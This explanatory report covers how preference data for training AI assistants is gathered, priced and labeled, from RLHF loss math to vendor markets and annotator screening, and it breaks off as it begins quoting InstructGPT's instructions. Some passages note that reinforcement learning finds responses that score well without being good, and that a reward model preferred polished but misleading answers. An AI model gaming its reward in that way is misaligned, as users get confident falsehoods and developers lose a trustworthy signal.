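# How human preference data for post-training is collected

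## What preference data is and how it trains a model

Preference data is a record of people's choices between answers written by a language model. Developers use it in the later stages of building an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. The first stage, pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, so the model becomes good at continuing documents but is still poor at answering questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A pretrained model completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. A model with further training gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

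All of that further training is called post-training. In Lambert's account, it now has three main parts: imitation of good example answers, training on preferences, and training on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Preference data is used in the second part. The people who make the choices are called annotators. The best-known way of using their choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a second model to predict what annotators will choose, then trains the assistant to produce responses that the second model predicts they will favor.

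### One comparison

In 2020 a team at the AI company OpenAI set out to train a model to summarize posts from the website Reddit. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, print one of the posts. A man of 20 has his first ever date the next day. The two of them will cycle to the beach, the weather is too poor for swimming, he is nervous, and he wants tips. That post is the prompt. Here are two summaries of it, in paraphrase:

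- Response A, from a model that had learned to imitate human-written summaries: he is going to the beach on a date with a girl he met a few days ago, and what should he bring and do?
- Response B, which the man wrote himself: first date after three years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified, and what should he bring and do?

An annotator reads the post and both summaries and picks one. Summary A leaves out that this is a first date. Summary B mentions the nerves but confuses the man's dating history, since he had a girlfriend for three years without ever going on a date. If the annotator picks A, the dataset gains one row containing the post, A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one. This row is a comparison, the basic unit of preference data. Many projects also record preference strength, which is how much better the chosen response is.

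Stiennon and colleagues collected tens of thousands of such rows and trained a model on them. Its summary of the same post includes the first ever date, the cycling, the nerves and the request for tips, which neither A nor B covered in full. The pattern held over the test set, where annotators preferred the summaries of a small model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human-written ones.

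### Why developers ask for comparisons

Developers train models partly by paying people to write good answers for the model to imitate, but the writer has to be able to produce the answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip. A backflip is hard for a person to demonstrate in a body with many joints and no human shape, and it is hard to write a formula that rewards one, but anyone can recognize one. The researchers showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. About an hour of these choices was enough to train the robot. They asked for comparisons rather than numerical scores because people found comparisons easier in some domains, and the choices were just as useful for learning.

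Helpfulness is a quality of the same kind. Nobody has a formula for whether an explanation is clear or a tone is kind. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early assistant from the AI company Anthropic. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most valuable where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". Lambert likewise treats the gap between judging an answer and writing one as a core reason the data works.

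That gap has limits, and some of the evidence comes from language models. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), models picked the right option from a list far more often than they produced the right answer unaided. Most of that advantage disappeared when the same models saw one option at a time and had to call it true or false. Multiple choice also guarantees that one option is right, while both answers in a comparison may be wrong. If people are at all similar, an annotator may find it easy to rank two answers and still be unable to tell whether either is correct.

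The chosen response is therefore only the better of the two shown. Both may be wrong, though a model can still learn from the difference between them. Annotators also miss errors. Bai and colleagues told their annotators that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the annotators often preferred answers with broken web links. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an annotator may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer.

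### From choices to scores

Training requires scores for responses that no annotator has read, which the comparisons don't cover. A reward model provides these scores. It is usually a copy of an early version of the assistant with a new final layer, so that it takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, r.

The link between such numbers and people's choices is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

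P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win. Bai and colleagues report that a difference of 1 in score equals about 174 Elo points.

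The model's prediction depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set theirs so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. Adding a different constant for each prompt also changes no prediction, so comparisons within each prompt can't show whether a good summary of the beach post deserves a higher score than a good recipe.

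Training starts from rough scores and improves them by reducing a loss, a number that is large when the prediction was bad:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the reward model scores response A one point above response B, it gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chose B, which had a 27% chance, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training then adjusts the reward model slightly, widening the gap between the scores in the first case and narrowing it in the second. The strength of the adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave to the response the annotator rejected, so it is nearly three times as strong in the second case. A common variant of the loss also requires a wider gap when the annotator's preference is strong.

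If 100 annotators label the pair and 63 choose A, no score gap fits every label, so the best gap is the one that minimizes the average loss. The average loss is 0.693 at a gap of 0 and 1.16 at a gap of 3, where the 37 labels for B each add a large loss. The minimum is 0.659, at a gap of log(0.63/0.37), or about 0.53, where the predicted probability of choosing A equals the observed share. Split opinion therefore produces a small score gap. In a live conversation, a pair usually gets only one label, so the averaging has to happen across similar pairs.

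The usual measure of how similarly people judge is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. With two options, choosing at random would give 50%. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the annotators who supplied the training data for OpenAI's assistant InstructGPT agreed 72.6% of the time. Bai and colleagues report about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators. If a population splits 63 to 37, two people drawn from it at random agree only 53% of the time (0.63² + 0.37²), so a 63% agreement rate does not mean a 63-to-37 split. Reward models predict people's choices about as well as other people do. Those trained by Ouyang and colleagues correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by annotators whose labels had trained them, and 69.6% of choices by annotators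 whose labels had not.

Bai and colleagues tested how well the Bradley-Terry curve describes real choices by sorting pairs of responses by score gap and checking how often people had chosen the higher-scoring response. The results closely matched the sigmoid for a reward model trained only on helpfulness data. When harmlessness data was mixed in, the model was slightly underconfident.

However, the curve cannot represent some patterns of preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the example of cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no three scores can reproduce. It also notes that pairwise choices alone cannot identify distinct groups of annotators, so a 63-to-37 split might reflect two groups with strong, opposite preferences or one population with a mild preference. To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were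 random, which caps any prediction at 95%, however wide the gap between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the model a local approximation that is useful because it gives a simple loss. That seems fair, given how well the scores track choices on familiar kinds of response.

### From scores to an assistant

Once the reward model exists, the annotators can step away for a while. The assistant receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (often one called proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The cycle repeats over many prompts, none of which needs a human label. Left alone, this process tends to find responses that score well without being good, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model:

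R = r − β log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability the assistant now gives the response, p_old is the probability before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if β is 0.1 and a response has become 20 times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or 0.3 points. Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty stops the assistant from collapsing onto one type of answer and keeps its responses close to the kind on which the reward model was trained.

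Some methods skip the separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023). *Direct Preference Optimization* starts with the penalized objective above and derives the ideal assistant for any given reward. Rearranging that equation gives the reward as β log(p_new / p_old) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison share a prompt, so the extra term cancels. The developer can then put the remaining expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the assistant on the comparisons in one step. DPO uses the same comparisons, so it changes little about how annotators work.

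With either method, it matters which model wrote the responses. On-policy data compares responses written by the model in training or a recent version of it. Lambert notes that the term is used more loosely here than in the rest of reinforcement learning, and covers responses from any model in the current family. Such data is useful because a reward model becomes less reliable as the assistant's responses drift away from those the reward model learned from. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) describes this problem as a built-in bias of RLHF. Bai and colleagues dealt with it by giving annotators updated models roughly every week.

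Recent experiments support this for both routes. In *CroCo* (2026), EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings after DPO on its own responses. When trained on another model's responses, it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained reward models on outputs from different sources. All of them got better at judging the kind of output they had trained on, but those trained on other models' outputs did not improve performance on the final task.

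The labels can also come from a language model that compares or rates responses. This is called AI feedback, and it uses the same loss function as human feedback. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs about a dollar or more, and an AI comparison less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but have biases that recur throughout the data. He does not think AI labels have completely replaced human ones.

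### What a collector has to decide

The loss is computed from a prompt, two responses and a label, and the developer has to decide where each comes from. The developer sets a budget and a number of comparisons, then decides whom to recruit as annotators, how to screen them, and whether they should apply the company's standard or their own. Prompts can come from a prepared list or from live conversation, and responses can come from one model or several. Annotators need a rating scale, with or without ties, and for long chains of reasoning the developer may want a verdict on every step. Pay and time limits affect how carefully annotators read, which affects how much checking the labels need and how to handle disagreements. The developer also has to choose languages and countries, and decide whether volunteers could do some of the work. These decisions affect the trained model's behavior and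 bear on how much of the labeling to hand over to AI feedback.

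## The documented campaigns, their size and their cost

Much of what outsiders know about collecting preference data comes from the few campaigns in the table below. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) compiled many of the table's figures from the developers' papers.

| Campaign | Who made the judgments | Volume and schedule |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | About 40 contractors, from the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI | Rankings of 4 to 9 responses for about 51,000 prompts |
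| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | US workers from the task site Amazon Mechanical Turk, later also from Upwork | About 160,000 published comparisons, with updated models roughly every week |
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | Number not published | About 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | Number not published | Total not published; some items rank three responses |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) and HelpSteer3 (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA | Paid annotators from outside companies, including Scale AI | About 10,000 response pairs, then more than 40,000 |

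The first three campaigns are three to four years old, and their annotators judged much weaker models than today's. They still matter because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described them in more detail than anything they have built since. The HelpSteer datasets are newer, and anyone can download them. Lambert calls them the largest recent sets of human preferences that a developer has released for its models.

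The volumes are hard to compare because the developers counted different things. An InstructGPT annotator ranked several responses to one prompt, and OpenAI then split each ranking into pairs. Four responses make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so 51,000 prompts could yield between 300,000 and 1.8 million comparisons before OpenAI dropped the ties. By that count, 40 people may have produced as many comparisons as Meta's whole campaign. But many of those pairs add little new information, because an annotator who ranks A above B and B above C never chooses separately between A and C. Meta used single pairs mainly to cover a wider variety of prompts for the same effort.

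About 41,000 of the InstructGPT prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Chalkidis finds it unclear how customers could have given preferences without guidelines. More likely, they supplied only the prompts, which they had typed into OpenAI's service for their own purposes, and the contractors ranked the responses.

Anthropic's total excludes comparisons in which the annotator expressed only the weakest available preference, so its annotators probably made more than 160,000 judgments. Anthropic published the filtered dataset, and Meta used it, along with OpenAI's summarization comparisons and other public data, to start training its Llama 2 reward models while its own annotators were still working.

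Llama 2's preference dataset has about 140 times as many comparisons as HelpSteer2's. Preference datasets have no standard size, and a team with a modest budget may still be able to build one.

### What developers still disclose

Chalkidis, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, searched public documentation up to August 2025 for answers to ten questions about six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The questions included who chose the objectives, how the developer hired and prepared annotators, how many judgments it collected and whether it published them. Most of the answers came from the papers on InstructGPT, Anthropic's 2022 assistant and Llama 2.

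The drop in disclosure is clearest at OpenAI. Its InstructGPT paper describes how many annotators there were, where they lived, how old they were and how the company had tested them. A year later, OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 report that it had collected additional comparisons to train its reward models, but did not say how many. Chalkidis found nothing about the hiring of annotators in that report or in the later documents up to GPT-5.

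Anthropic wrote in its Claude 3 documentation that it used several data work platforms, which engage and manage the workers, and that the tasks included selecting preferred outputs, rating outputs against a range of criteria and trying to provoke unsafe behavior. The Claude 4 documentation of May 2025 has a similar statement. Neither document gives the number of workers or judgments.

Google's first Gemini report mentions human raters who gave relative preferences and feedback on single responses, but again gives no volume. For Gemma, its open-weight family, Google published little more than a sentence about collecting preference pairs. Meta described Llama 3's data collection in a fair amount of detail, including a step in which annotators edited the response they had chosen. This step produced the rankings of three responses. For Llama 4, Meta published only a line about combining synthetic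 data with human data from vendors, which are companies that recruit and manage annotators for AI developers. Alibaba listed the criteria its annotators applied for Qwen 2.5, including truthfulness and conciseness, but didn't say who the annotators were or how much they labeled.

Of the five companies, only Anthropic has published preference data (the 2022 dataset) from the model family in the survey. OpenAI's public comparisons, 179,000 of summaries and 16,900 of long answers to questions, come from earlier research.

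Part of the explanation is that academic papers gave way to technical reports and system cards, which mostly cover benchmark scores, safety tests and new capabilities. Competition is another reason. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, the leading vendor at the time. OpenAI and Google, both large customers of Scale and rivals of Meta, then reportedly began winding down their work with it (Perrigo, 2025, *How Meta’s $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry*). Garrett Lord, who runs the competing vendor Handshake, told Perrigo that laboratories don't want rivals to learn what data they use, and compared revealing it to a carmaker letting competitors walk through its factory.

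Chalkidis worries that this silence hides the labor. According to the Claude documentation, language models had not taken over the judging, at least up to 2025, though the silence makes it easy to suppose they had. Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

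### Buying data from a vendor

A developer can hire its own annotators, as OpenAI partly did for InstructGPT, but many now use a vendor. Lambert describes buying from a vendor, from the buyer's side, when the field is moving quickly.

Finding a vendor depends partly on connections. Good vendors can organize only so many skilled people at a time, so they favor customers with large budgets or famous names, and a new company may have to wait. Vendors often discount the first batches to win a customer's later business. Lambert also reports that some vendors failed to deliver what they had agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action, and that others advertised customers they had never worked with. The default contract may forbid the buyer from releasing what it makes with the data, which matters to anyone planning an open dataset.

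The buyer and vendor then agree on dates and instructions, which are often a long document full of corner cases and priorities. Annotators who can judge mathematics or code are in such demand that the buyer must reserve them weeks ahead. If the buyer postpones collection by a month, the vendor may have promised those annotators to someone else.

Vendors deliver the data in weekly batches, over about six weeks in Lambert's example of a small contract worth around $500,000. In the first weeks, the buyer inspects the labels, finds where annotators interpreted the instructions differently than it intended, and asks for changes. It will probably discard a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. The buyer hopes that by the fourth or fifth week, training on the data visibly improves the model.

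This schedule is demanding because the annotators compare responses from the buyer's own model. The buyer has to keep that model running for them and, within days of receiving each batch, train on it, measure the result and tell the vendor what to change. A team without a working training pipeline can't do this, so it learns too late what was wrong with the first batches and spends the final weeks collecting comparisons between responses from a model it no longer trusts. Example answers written by people are easier to buy because they don't depend on the current model's output.

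Even experienced buyers waste a lot of preference data. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of it probably never reaches a final model, and he treats this as a normal business cost.

### What one comparison costs

If an annotator earns $30 an hour and takes ten minutes to read a prompt and two responses and choose between them, each comparison costs $5, or $15 if three people label the same pair. With one label each, a million pairs would cost $5 million, and a campaign the size of Llama 2's would cost $7 million, though Meta may have paid a very different rate.

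The cost of a comparison depends on the time it takes as well as the hourly wage. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs about a dollar or more. At $30 an hour, a dollar pays for two minutes of work, which is enough to compare two short replies to a casual question but not to check two long answers about tax law. Specialists are also paid more. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) gives an average rate of $95 an hour at the vendor Mercor, at which ten minutes of work costs nearly $16.

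The developer's bill also includes the vendor's share. Mercor passes on about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to 茄子's (2026) Chinese report on its finances, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. At that rate, an annotator's $30 an hour becomes $45 on the developer's bill, and the $5 comparison becomes $7.50. Lambert's $500,000 contract would then buy about 67,000 comparisons, or six weeks of full-time work for 46 people, close to the size of the InstructGPT workforce. If the buyer discards a fifth of the labels, each remaining label costs about $9.40.

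### Total spending

Lord of Handshake estimated in June 2025 that each leading laboratory spends about $1 billion a year on human data. Lu, writing on a recruiting company's blog, presents the figure as the result of a TIME investigation, but Perrigo's TIME article attributes it only to Lord. The article gives no method behind the estimate and no definition of human data. Lord sells data to these laboratories, which gives him some view of their budgets and makes the figure an informed guess, but also gives him a reason to describe the market as large.

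The revenue of the vendors offers a rough check. Sacra's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* (2026), from a firm that researches private companies, has estimates for several of them:

- Scale AI: $1.5 billion a year
- Surge: $1.2 billion
- Handshake: $1.1 billion
- Mercor: $1 billion

These estimates total $4.8 billion. If about five large developers accounted for most of that, each would be spending roughly Lord's figure. The total is rough because some of the estimates are extrapolated to a full year from a recent month or quarter, and they don't all refer to the same date. Scale also sells software applications, and not every customer is an AI laboratory.

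The figures for Mercor are firmer because they come from company financial records seen by The Information. They show gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it, or roughly $560 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind assistants. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg) reported that Handshake's annualized revenue from AI training was nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million, which is close to Sacra's estimate. Scale seems to have kept growing despite losing customers. Scale AI (2026) called 2025 its biggest year of revenue, with more than $1 billion in new business, though new business is not the same as revenue.

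A billion dollars is also within a large laboratory's means. OpenAI's audited accounts show research and development costs of $7.81 billion in 2024, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. They show $19.18 billion for 2025, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026), and Lord's figure would be about 5% of that. So $1 billion is believable as an order of magnitude for the biggest buyers, and the trend has been upward since he gave the figure.

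Very little of that money can be going to simple comparisons. At $5 each, $1 billion would buy 200 million of them every year, more than 140 times the Llama 2 dataset. Perrigo reports that the laboratories now mostly want expert data, such as a specialist's step-by-step written solution to a problem. Hornstein and Weinberg describe lawyers, doctors and PhD holders grading models' answers. This work is closer to preference data, but it is slower and more expensive than picking one of two chat replies. None of these totals lists spending on comparisons separately.

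Human data may cost more than computing, on one narrow definition. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, compared the combined estimated 2024 revenue of major labeling companies, including Scale, Surge and Mercor, with the total computing cost of training leading models of that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost. They also calculated that labeling costs had grown 88-fold in a year, but this came largely from Mercor's rise from almost nothing, and they don't expect such growth to continue.

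Two of Zhu and Kang's examples depend heavily on the price of a label. The Chinese company MiniMax trained its M1 model with reinforcement learning on about 140,000 examples, using roughly $500,000 of computing. Zhu and Kang assume that a person would charge $100 to produce each example, so the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. MiniMax didn't necessarily pay people for any of it. A price of $100 may be fair for a hard problem with a verified answer, but at $5 each, the price of a simple comparison, the same number of items would cost $700,000, only 1.4 times as much as the computing. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, they estimate that 600 annotations would cost $60,000, compared with $360 for computing. Even at a far lower price per annotation, the data would cost more than the computing.

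The larger weakness is that the computing total covers only the final training run of each model, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that companies also pay for experiments, synthetic data generation and training models they never release. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, according to reports collected by the research group Epoch AI. Scale AI's revenue from all its customers that year was about $870 million, less than a third of that amount, so a laboratory's full computing bill almost certainly exceeds what it pays for human data.

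## Recruiting and screening annotators

Within the limits of their instructions, annotators decide which answers a model is trained to favor. Two developers have described in detail how they chose annotators. OpenAI tested candidates for InstructGPT before hiring them, while Anthropic let people start work and kept the ones who wrote good conversations. Both accounts date from 2022, when most annotators were generalists, whereas vendors now look for lawyers, doctors and programmers.

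### OpenAI's screening test

Some of the prompts that OpenAI's customers had typed in touched on sensitive subjects. Ouyang and colleagues wanted annotators who would notice harmful text and who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. They gave candidates from Upwork and Scale AI three exercises and a question:

- **Flagging:** The researchers marked which texts in a set were likely to provoke strong negative feelings, for example because they were toxic, sexual or political. Candidates marked the same texts.
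- **Ranking:** Candidates ranked several responses to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels.
- **Writing:** Candidates answered sensitive prompts that needed a careful reply, and the researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7.
- **The question:** "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?"

OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic group. To build a team that could recognize offensive speech about many groups, it instead asked candidates about their ability to do this, although this relied on their own estimates.

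The researchers looked for 75% agreement with their own labels on flagging and ranking, and an average writing grade of 6 out of 7. They treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively, though from anonymized results.

For ranking, 75% is a demanding standard. When OpenAI's researchers judged summaries for the earlier Reddit project, they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If the two tasks were similarly hard, a candidate who reached 75% agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The flagging score is harder to interpret because it depends on the mix of texts. If only a quarter of the texts were sensitive, a candidate who flagged nothing would score 75%.

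A test of agreement selects people who share the developer's taste. A candidate who ranks carefully by a different standard can score as low as one who ranks carelessly. Selecting for agreement may be what a developer wants when the task is to spot threats or slurs, but when annotators judge overall quality, it makes their labels partly reproduce the researchers' preferences, even before any instructions are written. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the model on their own preferences as well as the annotators', though they attribute their influence to the instructions they wrote and their answers to annotators' questions in a shared chat room.

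The screening may have made little difference to how annotators judged everyday answers. OpenAI hired a second group from the same sources without testing them, and didn't train on their labels. This group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened annotators did. Its members also agreed with one another slightly more often (77.3% versus 72.6%). But much of the screening concerned sensitive text, which appeared in only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts. A difference in how the two groups handled those prompts would barely change the overall preference rate.

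### Who passed the test

Of the roughly 40 annotators, 19 answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35. Half were men and 44% were women. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, Americans 17%, and seven other countries had one person each. All had finished high school and 37% had a master's degree, but nobody had a doctorate.

These percentages come from very few people. The 22% who were Filipino were four people, and more than half the team didn't reply, so the full team could have looked quite different. The ethnicity figures are also hard to interpret. Just over half of the respondents chose "Southeast Asian", far more than the number of Filipinos. The published categories include no South Asian option, so some of the Bangladeshis probably chose the nearest one.

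The survey also can't show whether an annotator's background affected the labels. Ouyang and colleagues think it may have, since some tasks called for value judgments. They say the group did not represent everyone who would use the model. To save money, they usually had only one person label each comparison, which makes it hard to separate an annotator's taste from the difficulty of the prompts they received. They kept the team small because it was easier to communicate closely with a few full-time annotators.

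### Anthropic's selection by writing

Bai and colleagues began with US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who held its "master" qualification, which Amazon gives to people with a strong record on the site. They had also tried the site's general and international workers. Spot checks suggested that those workers' data was considerably worse, though the researchers did not study this systematically.

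About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations, looking mainly for sophistication and variety, and made a list of those to keep for the rest of the project. They vetted later hires from Upwork just as lightly. They banned a few people for very poor work but didn't filter anyone by how well their choices matched the researchers' own.

Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and drew the model into interesting discussions would also be better judges of its answers. Writing was quicker to check than labels, and a researcher could assess it by intuition. They also hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller dataset checked more intensively.

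Screening annotators by reading their conversations suited the job, because Anthropic's annotators wrote their own side of each conversation as well as choosing between responses. A dull writer with good judgment would still have supplied dull prompts. Reading the conversations tested annotators' writing directly, but Anthropic had to guess that good writers would also judge responses well. The group was also rather small. If the 80% share held for all 160,000 published comparisons, those 20 people made an average of about 6,400 each.

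Later checks gave some support to the decision to favor quantity. The researchers agreed with the annotators on 63% of about 320 comparisons, a rate they called poor. Yet the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. Training on many labels can average out individual mistakes. The same model chose correctly 86% of the time on a separate set of comparisons designed to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with an average human score of 75% reported by another research team.

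The model's three most confident mistakes on that set were all failures of honesty, in which it preferred a polished but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance. In the worst case, the polished answer explained how US presidential elections work but gave the wrong number of electors. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model failed partly because people had written this answer, while the model had trained only on text from language models. Even so, an annotator's ability to hold a lively conversation doesn't show that they would catch a wrong number.

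### The market for specialists

OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's annotators to skip items that required expertise they lacked. If the annotators are all generalists, this rule leaves the hardest technical questions unlabeled. That is a bigger problem for a laboratory that wants its model to draft contracts than it was in 2022, when almost half the prompts asked the model to generate text such as a short story.

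The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a feature that appears in Chinese on 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). In his account, the industry had begun to worry that chatbots trained on ratings sounded clever but were not reliable enough to be useful. Software was an exception because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so laboratories began paying professionals to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a response. Other specialists use the rubrics to judge chatbots' answers.

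Mercor, the vendor that has grown fastest on this demand, started in 2023 as a recruitment platform that matched overseas engineers with technology companies. It changed direction after AI developers kept asking for professionals who could produce training data. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) puts its network at more than five million experts. Foody runs the company and was announcing a $20 billion valuation, so the number is partly advertising. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays about 30,000 contractors a day, or about 0.6% of that network. Most of the five million have presumably done little or no work yet.

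Other vendors also advertise their annotators' credentials. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge AI mentions Supreme Court litigators and musicians with platinum records. On Prolific, a British platform long used for academic surveys, experts now make up 30% of participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Vendors also recruit well outside the traditional professions. Dzieza found job advertisements for chefs, archivists, private detectives, police sergeants and an expert in the humor of North American teenagers. The humor expert had to be able to explain the jokes in clear, logical language.

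Mercor selects annotators through an application, an interview with an AI system about the applicant's field, and a staff review (Fortune, 2026). One of Dzieza's interviewees, a former journalist he calls Katya, was interviewed on camera by Melvin, a male voice without a face, which asked specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later, she received an offer that required a background check and monitoring software on her computer.

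An interview like this can show that someone knows a field and can talk about it, but it is weaker evidence of which of two answers they would choose. OpenAI's ranking exercise measured that directly. The work may also have little to do with the person's credentials. Katya's first project, which involved writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics, ended within days. Mercor then offered her a job rating chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practicing English. The introductory video call was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

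The job market affects who applies. Handshake, which began as a job site for students and recent graduates, found in August 2025 that postings had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications per posting had risen by 26%. Several of Dzieza's interviewees had lost work to AI before they began training it. Vendors can therefore find qualified people easily, but the people who have time for unpredictable contract work may not be typical of their profession.

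### Whether experts label better

Expertise clearly helps annotators judge answers to some questions. For example, a person who knows no tax law will struggle to tell which of two answers about it is correct. It is less clear how much expertise helps them judge qualities such as clarity or tone, and few studies have had experts and crowdworkers judge the same material.

One that did used summaries. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowdworkers' median scores with experts' scores on four qualities, using alpha, a measure on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance:

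| Quality | Agreement between crowdworkers and experts (alpha) |
|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.06 |
| Coherence | 0.02 |
| Consistency | −0.35 |
| Fluency | −0.39 |

The crowdworkers also failed to separate the four qualities, as if each had formed one overall impression and used it to rate all four. Two language models matched the experts much better on everything except fluency, and one of them, Gemma 3, reached 0.65 for consistency. The models also disagreed with the experts on fluency, so the crowdworkers were not necessarily at fault there.

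This is strong evidence against substituting crowd scores for expert scores, but weaker evidence about comparisons. Alpha falls when people use a scale differently. It could be negative even if crowdworkers put the summaries in the same order as the experts but scored them all a point lower. Crowdworkers might do better at choosing the better of two responses, because that doesn't require a scale.

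Crowd labels may also be poor for reasons other than a lack of expertise. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers assessed 900 assistant responses, with about five people judging each one. Despite attention checks, the alpha between one worker and the average of the others was only 0.32. The researchers reviewed cases where the workers disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model and tended to side with the model. They suggest that the workers may have known too little about the subject or spent too little time on each response. The study had no expert group, so it can't distinguish between these explanations, which have different remedies. If the problem is time, a developer can fix it by paying the same workers to spend longer on each response.

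Experts disagree among themselves too, and how much depends on what they are judging. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support replies on three qualities called soothe, reframe and endorse. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.80 for soothe and 0.69 for reframe but only 0.40 for endorse. The endorse estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

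*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) reports a test closer to ordinary preference data. For each of four communities, three experts on that community compared 50 pairs of responses, one written by a model and one by a community member, and chose the more relevant and authentic one. The experts agreed only moderately with each other. The combined verdict of language models matched the expert majority about 78% of the time, and the researchers concluded that it was as reliable as another human annotator. They didn't test whether outsiders would have done worse.

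These results support paying for specialists where an answer's quality depends on facts that other people can't check. They give much less reason to expect one expert's judgment to settle questions of tone or style. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats experts' disagreement on subjective questions as something to study, not merely an error to remove from the data. On that view, a developer hiring specialists still has to decide whose standards it wants, as OpenAI did when it scored candidates against its own researchers.

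## What annotators are told to prefer

Two careful annotators can disagree about which answer is better because one values thoroughness and the other caution. Developers write guidelines to settle such differences. In 2022, OpenAI defined its criteria and told annotators what to do when those criteria conflicted, while Anthropic mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

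### InstructGPT's instructions

Ouyang and colleagues published part of the instructions for their final evaluations, in which annotators judged the finished models. Annotators read a user's request and several responses, and assessed the responses on three criteria:

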